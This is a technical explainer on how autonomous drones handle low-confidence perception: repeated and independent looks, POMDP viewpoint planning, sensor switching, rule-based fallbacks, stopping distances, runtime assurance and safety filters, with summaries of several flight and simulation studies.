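With the five-look rule, the drone lands on four times as many people as it does with a single look, even though it has gathered more evidence, because the rule ignores the earlier "blocked" readings. Independent looks are very valuable when the drone counts all of them, but they make this rule more dangerous because each one is another chance for error.

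The same thing happens with confidence scores. Suppose a person is in the yard, and the model's confidence in "clear" stays between 0.5 and 0.8 except in one frame, where it reaches 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the loop keeps that frame, in which the model was most overconfident. Converting the scores by conformal prediction does not prevent this, because the loop picks frames for their high scores and nobody picked the calibration pictures that way.

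The drone can avoid the problem by counting every reading. With the numbers used here, the chance of a person below depends only on how many more "clear" than "blocked" readings the drone has received. If the drone may land only when that chance is below 0.5%, it needs two more "clear" readings than "blocked" ones. If one early reading is "blocked", it therefore needs three "clear" ones instead of two.

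### Turning, stepping aside and backing up

If another frame from the same place won't help, the next easiest option is a small movement. Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, tested four such movements on a quadrotor flying through dense forest: turning 45° left or right, and moving half a metre left or right. Each took five seconds.

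A separate network decided when to use them. It followed the approach of *Introspective Perception* (2016), which predicts failures from the input image rather than from the perception model's confidence. This approach can therefore flag an overexposed image even if the model reports high confidence.

The best manoeuvre depends on the cause. Turning away from the sun removes glare, while a sideways step can help when a large obstacle fills the view. Labelling thousands of pictures by cause would have been impractical, so Saxena and colleagues recorded which manoeuvres worked. They carried the quadrotor by hand through a forest for more than 20 km and performed one manoeuvre at each of 825 predicted failures. They then trained two classifiers on this data. Given a picture x, the first estimates the probability p₊(y | x) that a successful manoeuvre was y, and the second estimates the probability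 p₋(y | x) that a failed one was y. In flight, the drone chooses the manoeuvre with the highest ratio p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x).

In more than 6 km of test flights, the chosen manoeuvre ended the failure 66% of the time, compared with 43% for one picked at random. Almost any change of view therefore ends many failures, and knowing which way to move ends considerably more. Saxena and colleagues apparently counted a recovery when the failure signal cleared, which is easier than mapping the trees correctly.

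A person took over after three failed manoeuvres in a row, or when the drone came dangerously close to an obstacle. If the attempts were independent, all three would fail only 4% of the time, but when one manoeuvre fails in a part of the forest, the next will probably fail there too. The drone flew more than 1,200 m on average between interventions, over twice as far as an earlier system without failure prediction. At that average, 6 km of flying includes only about five interventions, so the comparison is rough. In his thesis, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, Saxena (2017) added manoeuvres that the drone makes before any failure, whenever the software predicts that a different view would improve perception.

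Small movements can add danger. Saxena and colleagues wanted manoeuvres that would not expose the drone to new hazards while its perception was unreliable. Turning on the spot meets that condition fairly well. In a forest with about two trees in every 4 by 4 m, a sideways step is more questionable, because the navigation camera faces forwards and may not have covered the space beside the drone.

In Zhang and Jiao's method, the drone instead brakes when the picture disappears and retraces up to half a metre of its own path. It is unlikely to hit anything stationary there because it has just flown through that space. If the picture stays dark, the drone waits, and after six seconds it continues along the route. The table gives the number of completed flights out of 96 with one of the flight controllers they tested.

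| Response | Dark for 8 seconds | Dark along 1.35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as planned | 70 | 69 |
| Hover and wait | 93 | 0 |
| Brake and back up | 92 | 70 |
| Brake and back up, with position corrections from a stored map | 93 | 85 |

With this controller, backing up did almost as well as hovering in the timed outage, but in the dark stretch it did better than carrying on only when the drone could also use a map. With a second controller and no map, backing up raised the number of completed flights from 66 to 94 in the timed outage and from 78 to 83 in the dark stretch. It typically added 9 to 13 seconds to a 32-second flight.

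A drone's position estimate drifts while its cameras are dark. If the picture returns over scenery the drone has already observed, the software can match the two views and remove 92 to 98% of the accumulated error. If the drone flies on to the far side of the dark stretch, the scenery is new to it, and the position estimate may jump when the picture returns. A drone that has lost track of its position therefore does better to look for familiar scenery first, even if the route ahead is short.

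### Choosing a viewpoint

A drone that can fly anywhere around the yard has a great many viewpoints to choose from. One way to rank them is by expected information gain, the amount of uncertainty that a look from each viewpoint should remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ_s b(s) log₂ b(s)

Here b is the drone's belief, the set of probabilities b(s) that it assigns to the possible states s of the yard. With two states, entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A 20% chance that a person is below gives 0.72 bits. The expected information gain of a viewpoint v is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the look:

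IG(v) = H(b) − Σ_o P(o | v) H(b_o)

where o is a possible reading and b_o is the belief after that reading. Suppose a tree partly covers the yard, so that a reading from straight above is wrong three times in ten, whereas one from the side is wrong once in ten. The view from above gains 0.08 bits and the view from the side 0.36 bits, so the side view is better if the drone can afford the trip. After one "clear" reading from the side, a further independent look would gain only about 0.07 bits.

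Although its information gain is small, the extra look could reduce the chance of landing on a person from 2.7% to 0.3%. Information gain doesn't account for consequences, so reducing uncertainty by one bit counts the same whether the object is a garden hose or a child.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes the consequences. It is a mathematical model for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Developers specify the possible states, actions and readings, how likely each reading is in each state, how each action may change the state, and a reward or penalty for each outcome. After an action a and a reading o, the software updates the belief:

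b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This is Bayes' rule adjusted for possible changes in the scene, since a person may have walked into the yard in the meantime. The planner then searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief.

For the yard, suppose that landing in an empty yard is worth 10 points, landing on a person costs 1,000, giving up costs 20, and moving to take another look costs 1. After one "clear" reading, the drone has these options:

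| Option | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Land now | −17.3 |
| Give up | −20 |
| Move, look again, and land only if the independent reading is "clear" | +2.6 |
| Take a frame that repeats the first reading, then land | −18.3 |

The extra look from a new place is by far the best choice, even if the drone gives up after a "blocked" reading. The redundant frame is worse than landing straight away, because it loses a point and changes nothing. However, a standard POMDP would treat the two looks the same, because its readings are independent given the state. Developers therefore have to include lasting causes of error, such as deep shade, in the state description.

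Planning this way also takes a lot of computation. With seven actions and two possible readings at each step, there are more than half a million five-step sequences, so planners on small drones examine only a sample of them.

### Flying closer

Sandino, Caccetta and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data*, ran a POMDP planner on board a quadrotor weighing less than 2 kg. The drone searched a 6 by 60 m strip of Australian grassland for a mannequin. The planner could move the drone in six directions or let it hover. It lost 50 points for a crash, 25 for leaving the search area, and at least 2.5 for each step without a detection. It gained 25 points for a possible detection, plus up to 25 more the lower the drone flew, and a further 50 for a confirmed detection. The developers had therefore written the advantage of closer views into the rewards,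 rather than leaving the planner to discover it.

In one flight, the detector's confidence was 20% from a height of 16 m, where a mannequin covered few pixels and a tree hid part of it. The planner moved the drone down to 10 m, where it had a clearer line of sight, and the confidence rose to 90%. These percentages are the share of recent frames in which the detector reported a person. Because the frames are so similar, detections in nine out of ten are much weaker evidence than nine independent detections.

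Sandino and colleagues compared three ways of searching for a mannequin. The drone flew a fixed pattern, let the planner control the whole search, or flew the pattern and handed control to the planner at each possible detection. The last method is the closest to looking again after a low-confidence flag. The researchers placed the mannequin either in the open or partly under a tree.

| Search method | Found in the open | Found under the tree | Flights with a false detection | Mean time to find it (open / tree) |
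|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 170 s (one figure for both) |
| Planner throughout | 4 of 7 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 12 | 146 s / 148 s |
| Pattern with re-inspection | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 12 | 392 s / 289 s |

These flights are too few to rank the methods. Sandino and colleagues conclude that the planner reduces false detections. This fits the flights that the planner controlled throughout, but not those with re-inspection. They attribute the false detections to objects, such as a parked car, that the detector misclassified as a person. When the drone flew closer to look again, the detector repeated the error. Most of the misses came from strong wind, which shook the drone and distorted its pictures, a problem that flying lower does not fix.

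Re-inspection was also slow. With the mannequin in the open, it took 223 seconds longer than the fixed pattern, almost a third of the roughly 12 minutes that the battery lasts.

The same idea can save energy over crop fields, because the drone doesn't have to fly low over everything. In *Adaptive path planning for efficient object search by UAVs in agricultural fields*, van Essen, van Henten and colleagues (2025) first have the drone photograph the whole field from 36 or 48 m. The software accepts detections above one confidence threshold and ignores those below another, and the drone visits the ones in between at 12 m. They tested this without flying the adaptive routes. Instead, software joined real photographs of artificial plants, about 10 cm across, in grass into large maps and cropped them to show what the camera would have captured at each point.

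When the plants grew in clusters, the route was 37% shorter than a complete pass at 12 m. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.867, compared with 0.891 for the complete pass. When the plants were spread evenly, the route was only 6% shorter, with an F1 score of 0.784 compared with 0.807. With more than about 80 to 120 evenly spread plants per hectare, the inspections made the route longer than a low pass over the whole field.

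Confidence also became a less reliable sign of a correct detection as the drone flew higher. The detector's average F1 score on single photographs fell from 0.83 at 12 m to 0.44 at 32 m, and its confidence in false and correct detections increasingly overlapped. Monte Carlo dropout separated false detections from correct ones no better at 12 or 24 m and took about five times as long. The drone has to choose its inspections from high up, where confidence is least reliable, so van Essen and colleagues ignored only detections with a confidence below 0.05. A plant that the detector misses completely still gets no inspection of its own, and the drone will find it only if it happens to be near a spot that the drone is already inspecting.

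Part of their method for combining two looks is worth copying. A detection from a lower altitude replaces an earlier one even if its confidence is lower, so a better view counts for more than a higher score. But if the second look is not from a lower altitude, the software keeps the detection with the higher confidence, which again favours overconfident errors.

The software also has to recognise that both looks show the same object. Position errors of up to 3 cm and angular errors of up to 1° had little effect on performance. At 10 cm and 2°, performance dropped noticeably because the software began to count one plant as several. A drone that descends towards a suspicious shape in a yard could similarly confuse it with a harmless shape nearby.

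### Switching to another sensor

A second sensor adds weight even on flights that don't need it, but its errors tend to have different causes from the first sensor's. A thermal camera records heat, so shade does not hide a person from it. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. It can detect the raised shape of a sleeping dog whose colour matches the ground, but it may not help with a flat tarpaulin.

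Suppose the thermal system misses 20% of people and gives a false alarm in 10% of empty yards. It is a worse detector than the colour camera, which misses 10%. But if both give a "clear" reading and their errors are independent, the chance that a person is below falls to 0.6%. If the drone takes a second colour frame instead, and that frame repeats the first frame's reading half the time, two "clear" readings leave a 1.6% chance.

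There is little flight evidence on looking again with a different sensor. Sandino and colleagues replaced the drone's colour camera with a thermal one and flew again with a detector trained on 5,175 thermal images. In their example, the detector's confidence rose from 32% to 83% as the drone came closer. They flew between 5:30 and 7:30 in the morning, at 7 to 14°C, when a warm body should stand out well from the ground. The contrast would probably be lower on a hot afternoon. These were preliminary flights, and the paper gives no hit rates for them. The flights show that getting closer can also help a thermal detector, but because the drone carried one camera at a time, they did not test how well a drone can switch or combine sensors in the air.

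### Replanning the route around informative scenery

A drone can also plan its flight so that the camera always has something useful in view. This takes continuous computation and affects the whole flight, but it may prevent some low-confidence flags. *SCREP* (Han, Lao Beyer and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, developed at MIT for drones that locate themselves indoors by camera.

A network trained on pictures of the building predicts which point in three-dimensional space each pixel shows. Software calculates the camera's position from these points. The network also estimates each point's uncertainty as the entropy H of its prediction. Every half-second, a planner revises the next 0.8 seconds of flight. It keeps the drone close to its given path but turns it so that reliable points stay in the picture. The planner weights each point by e^(−0.5H) and leaves out points whose entropy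 is above a limit.

In simulation, the root-mean-square position error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 21.5 cm, compared with 25.3 cm when the drone faced forwards and 46.4 cm when it kept a fixed heading. These are reductions of 15% and 54%. The paper's abstract describes them as reductions in mean error, but mean error fell by 9% and 45%. The comparison with facing forwards is more informative because the fixed-heading average includes one route with an error of 131 cm.

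Much of that gain did not depend on uncertainty estimates. A version of the planner that kept points in view without regard to their entropy had an error of 22.6 cm, so uncertainty accounts for about 1.1 cm of the 3.8 cm improvement over facing forwards. Weighting the points by entropy without discarding the worst ones raised the error to 24.0 cm. In another test, a real quadrotor flew in an arena while its software received simulated camera images, and the error was 20.7 cm, compared with 26.3 cm when facing forwards.

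Han and colleagues steer the camera towards points about which the network is already certain, which suits a drone that needs to know where it is. A planner that maximises information gain would instead favour views that could reduce the network's uncertainty, which is more useful for working out what is below. A delivery drone needs to do both, but a camera turned towards the familiar wall of the house may no longer cover the lawn.

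SCREP also assumes that low entropy means high accuracy. If somebody has moved the furniture and the network predicts the wrong position for it with low entropy, the planner will keep the camera on the furniture. Han and colleagues leave such changes, and changes in lighting, to future work.

### Mistakes that persist from every angle

A new viewpoint does not make up for a lack of trampolines in the training data, just as flying closer did not stop the Australian detector from mistaking the parked car for a person. Moving can still help if it makes the picture more like the training images, as a change of height sometimes does. If the model still reports low confidence after a real change of view, the cause is more likely to be a gap in its training data than a poor picture, and looking again is less likely to help.

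Persistent mistakes also limit what repeated "clear" readings can prove. Suppose the model cannot detect 2% of people from any viewpoint, perhaps because they are lying under a blanket. It misses the others about 8% of the time, independently on each look, so its overall miss rate is still 10%.

| "Clear" readings in a row | Chance of a person below if all misses are independent | Chance if 2% of people are always invisible |
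|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 10 | practically zero | 1.4% |

After three clear readings, the risk is about 20 times the figure calculated by treating the readings as independent, and it rises from the fourth look onwards. This is because a long run of clear readings is slight evidence that the model is missing someone. Ten in a row occur every time if the model cannot detect the person below, but only 35% of the time in an empty yard, where the model gives a false alarm on one reading in ten.

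If the drone instead follows the third "clear" reading with a "clear" reading from the thermal camera, and a blanket hides body heat from that camera no more often than the assumed 20%, the risk falls from 0.7% to less than 0.2%.

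## Which rule-based fallbacks exist, and when are they safe?

A fallback is safe if the drone can carry it out without the low-confidence perception output and starts it with enough room, height and battery to finish. For example, a drone that holds its position by GPS can usually hover above a yard when its perception model reports low confidence. Hovering is unreliable in fog if the drone holds its position by camera, because the fog that hides the yard also degrades the position estimate.

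### Ten common fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A speed estimate, and perception that still works at short range | The model is wrong at every range, or a fixed-wing aircraft is already close to stalling |
| Hover | A multirotor, a position or velocity estimate, and battery | The estimate comes from the camera in doubt, the wind is too strong, or something is moving towards the drone |
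| Climb | Spare thrust, a level attitude, a rough height, and free air above | Branches, wires or other aircraft are overhead |
| Retrace the flown path | A recorded path and a position estimate that has drifted little | Something has moved into the path, or the drift is wider than the gap the drone came through |
| Return home | A position estimate, a clear route, and enough battery for the wind | There is a strong headwind, a new obstacle such as a crane, or no GPS |
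| Land at once | Height above ground, and a clear surface | People, traffic or water are below |
| Divert to a prepared site | A position estimate, and a site within reach that somebody keeps clear | The site is too far away or occupied |
| Use a classical sensor | A rangefinder, radar or similar device that works without training | The danger depends on what an object is, rather than how far away it is |
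| Use a conservative planner | Reliable measurements of the free space nearby | The drone finds no route that satisfies the cautious rules and gets stuck |
| Hand over to a remote pilot | A radio link, a pilot who is free, and time | The link drops, or the pilot gets the same useless picture |

Climbing is often the best choice for the drone above the yard. The air overhead was clear a few seconds ago, when the drone descended through it, and climbing doesn't require the perception model.

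Slowing down, hovering and climbing leave the drone in the air with less battery, so engineers also have to define what it does next. The delivery drone might climb to 30 m, hover for 20 seconds and then fly home with the parcel. If home is 3 km away and the drone flies at 15 m/s, the trip takes 200 seconds in still air but 300 against a 5 m/s headwind. With 250 seconds of charge left, the drone can get home in still air but has to divert to a closer site in that headwind.

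Returning home usually means climbing to a preset height and flying straight back. That height only clears the obstacles that somebody knew about when choosing it. A prepared landing site reduces what the drone has to perceive, because a person can fence off the pad, mark it and keep it empty. But the operator needs enough sites for the drone to reach one from any point on its route.

A classical sensor measures distance using a known physical principle, but it cannot identify objects. A laser rangefinder might return the same reading, "flat surface, 4 m below", for a lawn and a pond covered in duckweed.

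A conservative planner replaces learned predictions with cautious rules. It might enter only space that the sensors have measured as free, and fly slowly enough to stop within it. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, combined such a baseline with a learned model on a camera-guided robot. When an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar pictures, detected a picture unlike the training data, the robot went back to the baseline. In familiar surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster with the learned model than with the baseline alone. A false alarm therefore only slows the trip.

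Caution may also lead a controller to look again. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) describes a test in which a learned planner steered a robot towards a doorway although the door blocked most of the robot's view. The robot crashed without a safeguard, but when a safety controller was able to take over, it turned the robot on the spot to see more of the surroundings before moving on.

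### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a monitor switches control from a complex, unproven function to a simpler one that engineers have verified. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) outlines a version for machines with learned components. A learned controller normally runs the machine, and a switch passes control to a verified safe controller when a runtime monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

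On the delivery drone, the complex function would be the perception model and the planner that uses it, and the safe controller might only climb and hover. If engineers can show that this controller keeps the drone safe starting from any recoverable state, and that the drone always switches to it before leaving those states, then the drone is safe whatever the complex function does, without anyone having to prove that the neural network is correct.

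Guerin and colleagues, at the French research institutes ONERA and LAAS-CNRS, turned to emergency landing because demonstrating very high integrity for flights over cities would make development prohibitively expensive. They propose requirements under which an emergency landing could count as a safety measure in an operator's risk assessment. However, their landing procedure relies on a neural network with its own monitor, so it is more complex than the fallback the Simplex architecture calls for.

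Fighter aircraft already have a system of this type, with the human pilot in place of the complex function. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that automatic ground collision avoidance compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up. This works because the height reading and terrain data do not come from the pilot, whose mistakes the system corrects. A drone often lacks that separation. If its perception model places a wall 40 m ahead when it is only 10 m away, a monitor that uses the same estimate will calculate that there is plenty of room.

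### Stopping distance and recoverable states

A recoverable state is one from which the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. The simplest case is a multirotor that flies straight towards an obstacle and falls back by braking. During the reaction time t it continues at its speed v and covers a distance of v × t. It then brakes with a constant deceleration a. Braking takes v / a seconds at an average speed of v / 2, which adds v² / (2a). The stopping distance is therefore

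d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the drone travels 5 m before it starts braking and 10 m while braking, or 15 m in total. A multirotor has to tilt by about 27° to brake this hard while holding its height.

| Case | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, reaction 0.5 s, braking at 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
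| Same, but reaction 0.8 s | 8 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| Same as the first case, but braking at 2.5 m/s² | 5 m | 20 m | 25 m |
| Same as the first case, but speed 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |

To switch safely, the drone must still be at least d from the obstacle when it receives the evidence that should raise the flag. If it is only 12 m away in the first case, it will have only 7 m left to brake and will hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. The drone also needs a margin for wind and position errors.

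Solving the equation for v gives the highest speed at which the drone can stop within a range R:

v = −a × t + √(a² × t² + 2 × a × R)

If the perception model is reliable up to 20 m, the drone may fly at up to 11.9 m/s. If haze cuts the reliable range to 8 m, the limit falls to 6.8 m/s. Slowing down is a sound fallback when perception still works at short range, and the drone can use this formula to calculate how much to slow down.

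The reaction time includes taking the picture, running the model and the monitor, and tilting the drone. A robot can crash if its reaction time is too long, as Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*. They drove a small wheeled robot towards an obstacle 70 cm away, and a monitor was supposed to stop it when the camera image no longer looked like a clear lane. The robot hit the obstacle in 5 of 40 runs. In all 40 runs, the monitor scored as abnormal at least one picture taken before the robot reached the obstacle, but in the five collisions the result arrived after the impact.

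Yuhas and colleagues' threshold was already so sensitive that a fifth of normal pictures would have exceeded it, so making the monitor stricter would have been the wrong remedy. They suspect the problem was the operating system, which could not guarantee when the monitor would finish. A drone's stopping distance should therefore be based on the longest possible reaction time, since an average would hide the slow cases. In *Demo Abstract* (2022), a monitor on the same type of robot always responded within 0.8 seconds, which was enough for a slow robot on a model road. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel up to 8 m in that time before it started braking.

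The same formula applies to a drone descending towards a yard. If it descends at 2 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds and can decelerate at 2 m/s², it needs 2 m to stop. Below that height, it will touch the ground even if it tries to climb away. A drone that stops its descent about 4 m up, as Amazon's does, can still climb away.

A fixed-wing aircraft needs room to turn rather than room to stop. Singletary and colleagues give the radius of a level turn as

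R = v² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 20 m/s and a bank of 45°, the radius is about 41 m. With half a second of reaction, the aircraft needs about 51 m ahead of it to turn away from a long wall, and somewhat more because it takes time to roll into the bank.

### Planning the fallback in advance

A drone crossing a road at low height may have no safe fallback partway across. It cannot land among the cars, and if it gets its position from a camera, it cannot hover reliably when the picture fails. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by changing normal flight so that a fallback is always available. In model predictive control (MPC), software plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the first step, then plans again.

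At each step, the software plans a normal route and a fallback route that begin with the same movement. The fallback must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the drone can stay safe without the perception model, such as landed beside the road at zero speed. It must also work for every wind and every perception error within chosen limits. If the monitor raises a flag at the next step, the drone follows the existing fallback instead of planning one from a position estimate that may be wrong.

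Developers must choose how much perception error the plan should tolerate. A high limit makes normal flight more cautious, because the drone must leave room for larger errors. A low limit lets the drone fly closer to obstacles, but the monitor triggers the fallback more often.

In a simulated road crossing, the drone slowed down and kept its option to land on the near side. It crossed only after the software had found a fallback that reached the far side. A second version that flew normally and looked for a fallback after vision had failed crash-landed on the road. In another simulation, the drone lost its vision during a landing and flew back up into open space, while a drone whose planner assumed perception would always work crashed. Both simulations used a perfect monitor and a simplified drone that moved in two dimensions, so they test the planning but provide little evidence about how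 reliable real low-confidence warnings are.

The recovery set in the landing experiment also does not account for battery life. The drone in the experiment stays safe by flying upwards indefinitely, but a real drone would eventually have to land.

Sinha and colleagues tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft that taxied along a runway, with braking to a stop as the fallback. They had trained the perception model on 40,000 pictures from clear mornings, and the weather or light could deteriorate during the test. To set the monitor's threshold, they adapted conformal prediction to whole runs rather than single pictures. For each of 100 recorded runs, they took the monitor's score at the first moment when the perception error exceeded the limit, if it ever did. If N runs contain such a failure, the method guarantees

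P(the aircraft stays within its limits) ≥ 1 − δ − 1 / (N + 1)

where δ is a risk that the developers choose. To promise a failure rate of at most 5% with a monitor that doesn't simply raise the flag all the time, they need at least 20 recorded failures. That is far fewer pictures than retraining would take. As with other conformal guarantees, the new runs must come from the same mix of conditions as the recorded ones.

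In 900 further runs, the monitor gave almost no false alarms even with the bound at 5%. With the bound at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. Over 80% of its stops prevented a failure, and the rest were unnecessary. However, stopping on a runway is an unusually easy fallback, and the result does not carry over to an aircraft in flight.

### When the fallback needs the sensor that failed

The main objection to rule-based fallbacks is that they may depend on the same sensor as the perception model. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by assuming that some measurements stay accurate after perception fails, and allowing their fallback to use only those. For the simulated drone, these are its orientation and velocity, which supposedly come from internal sensors.

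That is a demanding assumption for a small drone. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, and software adds up the accelerations to get velocity, so a small constant error in acceleration produces a velocity error that grows with time. After ten seconds, an uncorrected error of 0.1 m/s² produces errors of 1 m/s in velocity and 5 m in position. Most drones therefore correct the velocity with GPS or with a camera that measures how fast the ground moves across the image. If the camera is the only correction, the "internal" velocity becomes unreliable soon after the image does.

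Which fallbacks remain available depends on why the perception model reports low confidence. If it has never been trained on trampolines, the camera still works, and so does ordinary software that uses it to measure motion, so the drone can safely hover by camera. If the lens is wet, the perception model and the motion software both lose their input. A drone that cannot tell these causes apart should choose a fallback that works in both cases.

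The usual reply to the objection is that the fallback can use independent sensors. A rangefinder or radar can measure height above ground without a camera, and a barometer can give a rough height without any of these. The backup sensor only has to supply what the fallback needs. Climbing out of a yard requires very little information, but landing at once requires knowing what is on the ground, and a sensor that can detect this is almost a second perception system.

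Two different sensors may fail for the same reason. Suppose a camera and a lidar each fail on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on about one flight in a million. If fog causes a tenth of the camera failures and always disables the lidar as well, both fail on about one flight in 10,000, 100 times as often. Developers therefore learn more from testing both sensors in the same fog than from two separate reliability figures.

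The fallback may also share a computer with the perception model. In *Demo Abstract*, the robot ran the monitor, an object detector and a lane follower together. The processor was close to full load, the memory was full, and the object detector slowed drastically, but the lane follower still met its deadlines. If a drone runs its monitor, perception model and fallback on one processor, a heavier workload can delay all three just when the fallback has to start. Running the fallback on a separate small computer prevents this but adds some weight.

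### Handing over to a remote pilot

A remote pilot may recognise a trampoline or a covered pond that the perception model has never encountered. The pilot is therefore a good backup for gaps in the model's training, but a poor one for fog or glare, because the pilot sees through the same camera.

Sinha and colleagues criticise earlier designs that treated handover to a human as always safe. Suppose the pilot needs five seconds to notice the alarm, understand the picture and act. At 10 m/s the drone covers 50 m in that time and needs another 10 m to brake, so handover alone would be far too slow for an obstacle 20 m ahead. The drone has to brake or hover by itself first, and the pilot can then decide what to do. It needs a further fallback in case nobody answers or the radio link drops.

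The pilot's availability becomes a problem when one person supervises many drones. If each of 20 drones needs a minute of help every two hours, the pilot is busy for a sixth of the time, and roughly one request in six will have to wait. This assumes the requests are unrelated, but when fog covers a town, many drones may ask for help within the same minute.

### Freezing a command or changing it slowly

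A drone may keep following its last trusted command, but this is different from holding its position. If that command was "descend at 1 m/s", the drone will keep descending into the yard. Even a harmless command becomes outdated when the target moves.

Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, measured this effect in a study from July 2026. A fixed model predicted a drone's heading relative to a ground vehicle from the box that a detector drew around the vehicle. A gate accepted a prediction only if the box was large enough and the recent predictions varied little. If the gate rejected it, the system either repeated the previous command u or moved it a small way towards the new prediction p:

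u_new = (1 − α) × u_old + α × p

With α = 0.1, a previous command of 20° and a rejected prediction of 30° give a new command of 21°. After a long run of rejections, the system uses a different blending factor so the command can recover.

Ahmari and colleagues ran the method on recordings from an indoor laboratory, where a motion-capture system supplied the true heading. They then added random noise to the box's size or position. The table compares the average command error when both gate conditions are in force with that of a system that follows every prediction.

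| Condition | Predictions accepted by the gate | Follow every prediction | Freeze when rejected | Blend when rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 96.4% | 0.09° | 0.10° | 0.10° |
| Strongest noise in box size | 54.0% | 0.23° | 0.35° | 0.25° |
| Strongest noise in box position | 1.6% | 0.75° | 3.22° | 0.50° |

With the strongest position noise, the frozen command had over four times the error of following every unreliable prediction. The predictions the gate accepted were better, with an average error of 0.44°, but there were so few that the command was nearly always out of date. The frozen command was also the smoothest, so a developer who measured only smoothness would have preferred it.

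Blending clearly improved on freezing, but it beat following every prediction only in the last row. There the gate rejected over 98% of the predictions, so the blended command consisted almost entirely of rejected predictions. Blending probably worked there because the added noise was random and averaged out over time. If a detector locks on to the wrong vehicle, it makes the same error in every picture, and blending would steadily steer the drone towards that vehicle. The study did not compare blending with ordinary smoothing without a gate, which might have done as well against this noise. The data were recordings, so the commands never changed what the camera recorded next.

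### A safety filter on an F-16

A safety filter changes a command only as far as necessary to keep the aircraft within set limits. Singletary and colleagues (2026) tested their filter, Guardrails, in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits.

The filter has a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180°. From the aircraft's current state, software simulates this turn and finds the smallest margin h to any limit along the way, including whether the turn can be completed. If h is positive, the state is recoverable. This does the same job as the stopping distance, but for curved paths and several limits at once. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

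command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β × h) for positive h

The constant β sets how late the filter intervenes. When the drone is far from every limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally, but λ reaches 1 at a limit, where the backup has full control.

The researchers completed 14 tests in five flights, with limits on altitude, horizontal position and load factor (the force on the pilot as a multiple of normal weight), and report success in all 14. The aircraft stayed above its altitude floor and inside its permitted area even when the pilot steered towards the boundary. The load factor exceeded its limit of 4 by fractions of a g, because the filter limited the commanded load factor and the aircraft briefly overshot that command.

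The filter assumes that the position, height and attitude it receives from the onboard system are correct. Its safety proof applies to the aircraft's true state, and the paper does not analyse estimation errors. If the height reading were 200 feet too high, the filter would enforce a floor 200 feet too low without detecting the error. The underlying model also ignores wind and treats the aircraft as a single point. The flights are strong evidence that a filter can restrain a bad command when the state is known, but they did not test the filter with bad perception. A drone whose perception model reports low confidence would need an independent position source before it could use the filter in the same way.

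### Switching back and forth

If confidence stays close to the threshold, the drone may switch repeatedly between normal flight and the fallback. Each return to normal flight can bring it closer to the obstacle. In the earlier example, a drone that has slowed to 5 m/s needs 5 m to stop, but if it speeds up again to 10 m/s, it needs 15 m. Switching can also create oscillations that neither controller would produce alone.

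Hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback, reduces rapid switching between the fallback and normal flight. The drone might fall back when confidence drops below 0.90 and return to normal flight only when it rises above 0.95. A minimum dwell time also keeps the drone in the fallback for at least a set period. Suppose the drone checks ten pictures a second, and confidence varies randomly around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

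| Rule | Average time between switches | Share of time in the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.90 | 0.2 s | 50% |
| Enter below 0.90, leave above 0.95 | 1.1 s | 91% |
| Same thresholds, and at least 5 s in the fallback | 3.6 s | 97% |

Real confidence scores change more gradually, so all three rules would cause fewer switches than in this example. Even with both remedies, the drone here keeps returning to normal flight for a fraction of a second, because one high score is enough to end the fallback. It should require high confidence over a longer period, preferably from a different viewpoint, and stay in the fallback after a fixed number of returns. Before each return, it should also check that a fallback would still be available afterward.

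The delay must apply only to leaving the fallback. At ten pictures a second, also waiting for three low scores before falling back adds 0.2 seconds to the reaction time, which adds 2 m to the stopping distance at 10 m/s. That may be worthwhile if it prevents many false alarms, but the drone then has to fly more slowly or keep further away from obstacles.

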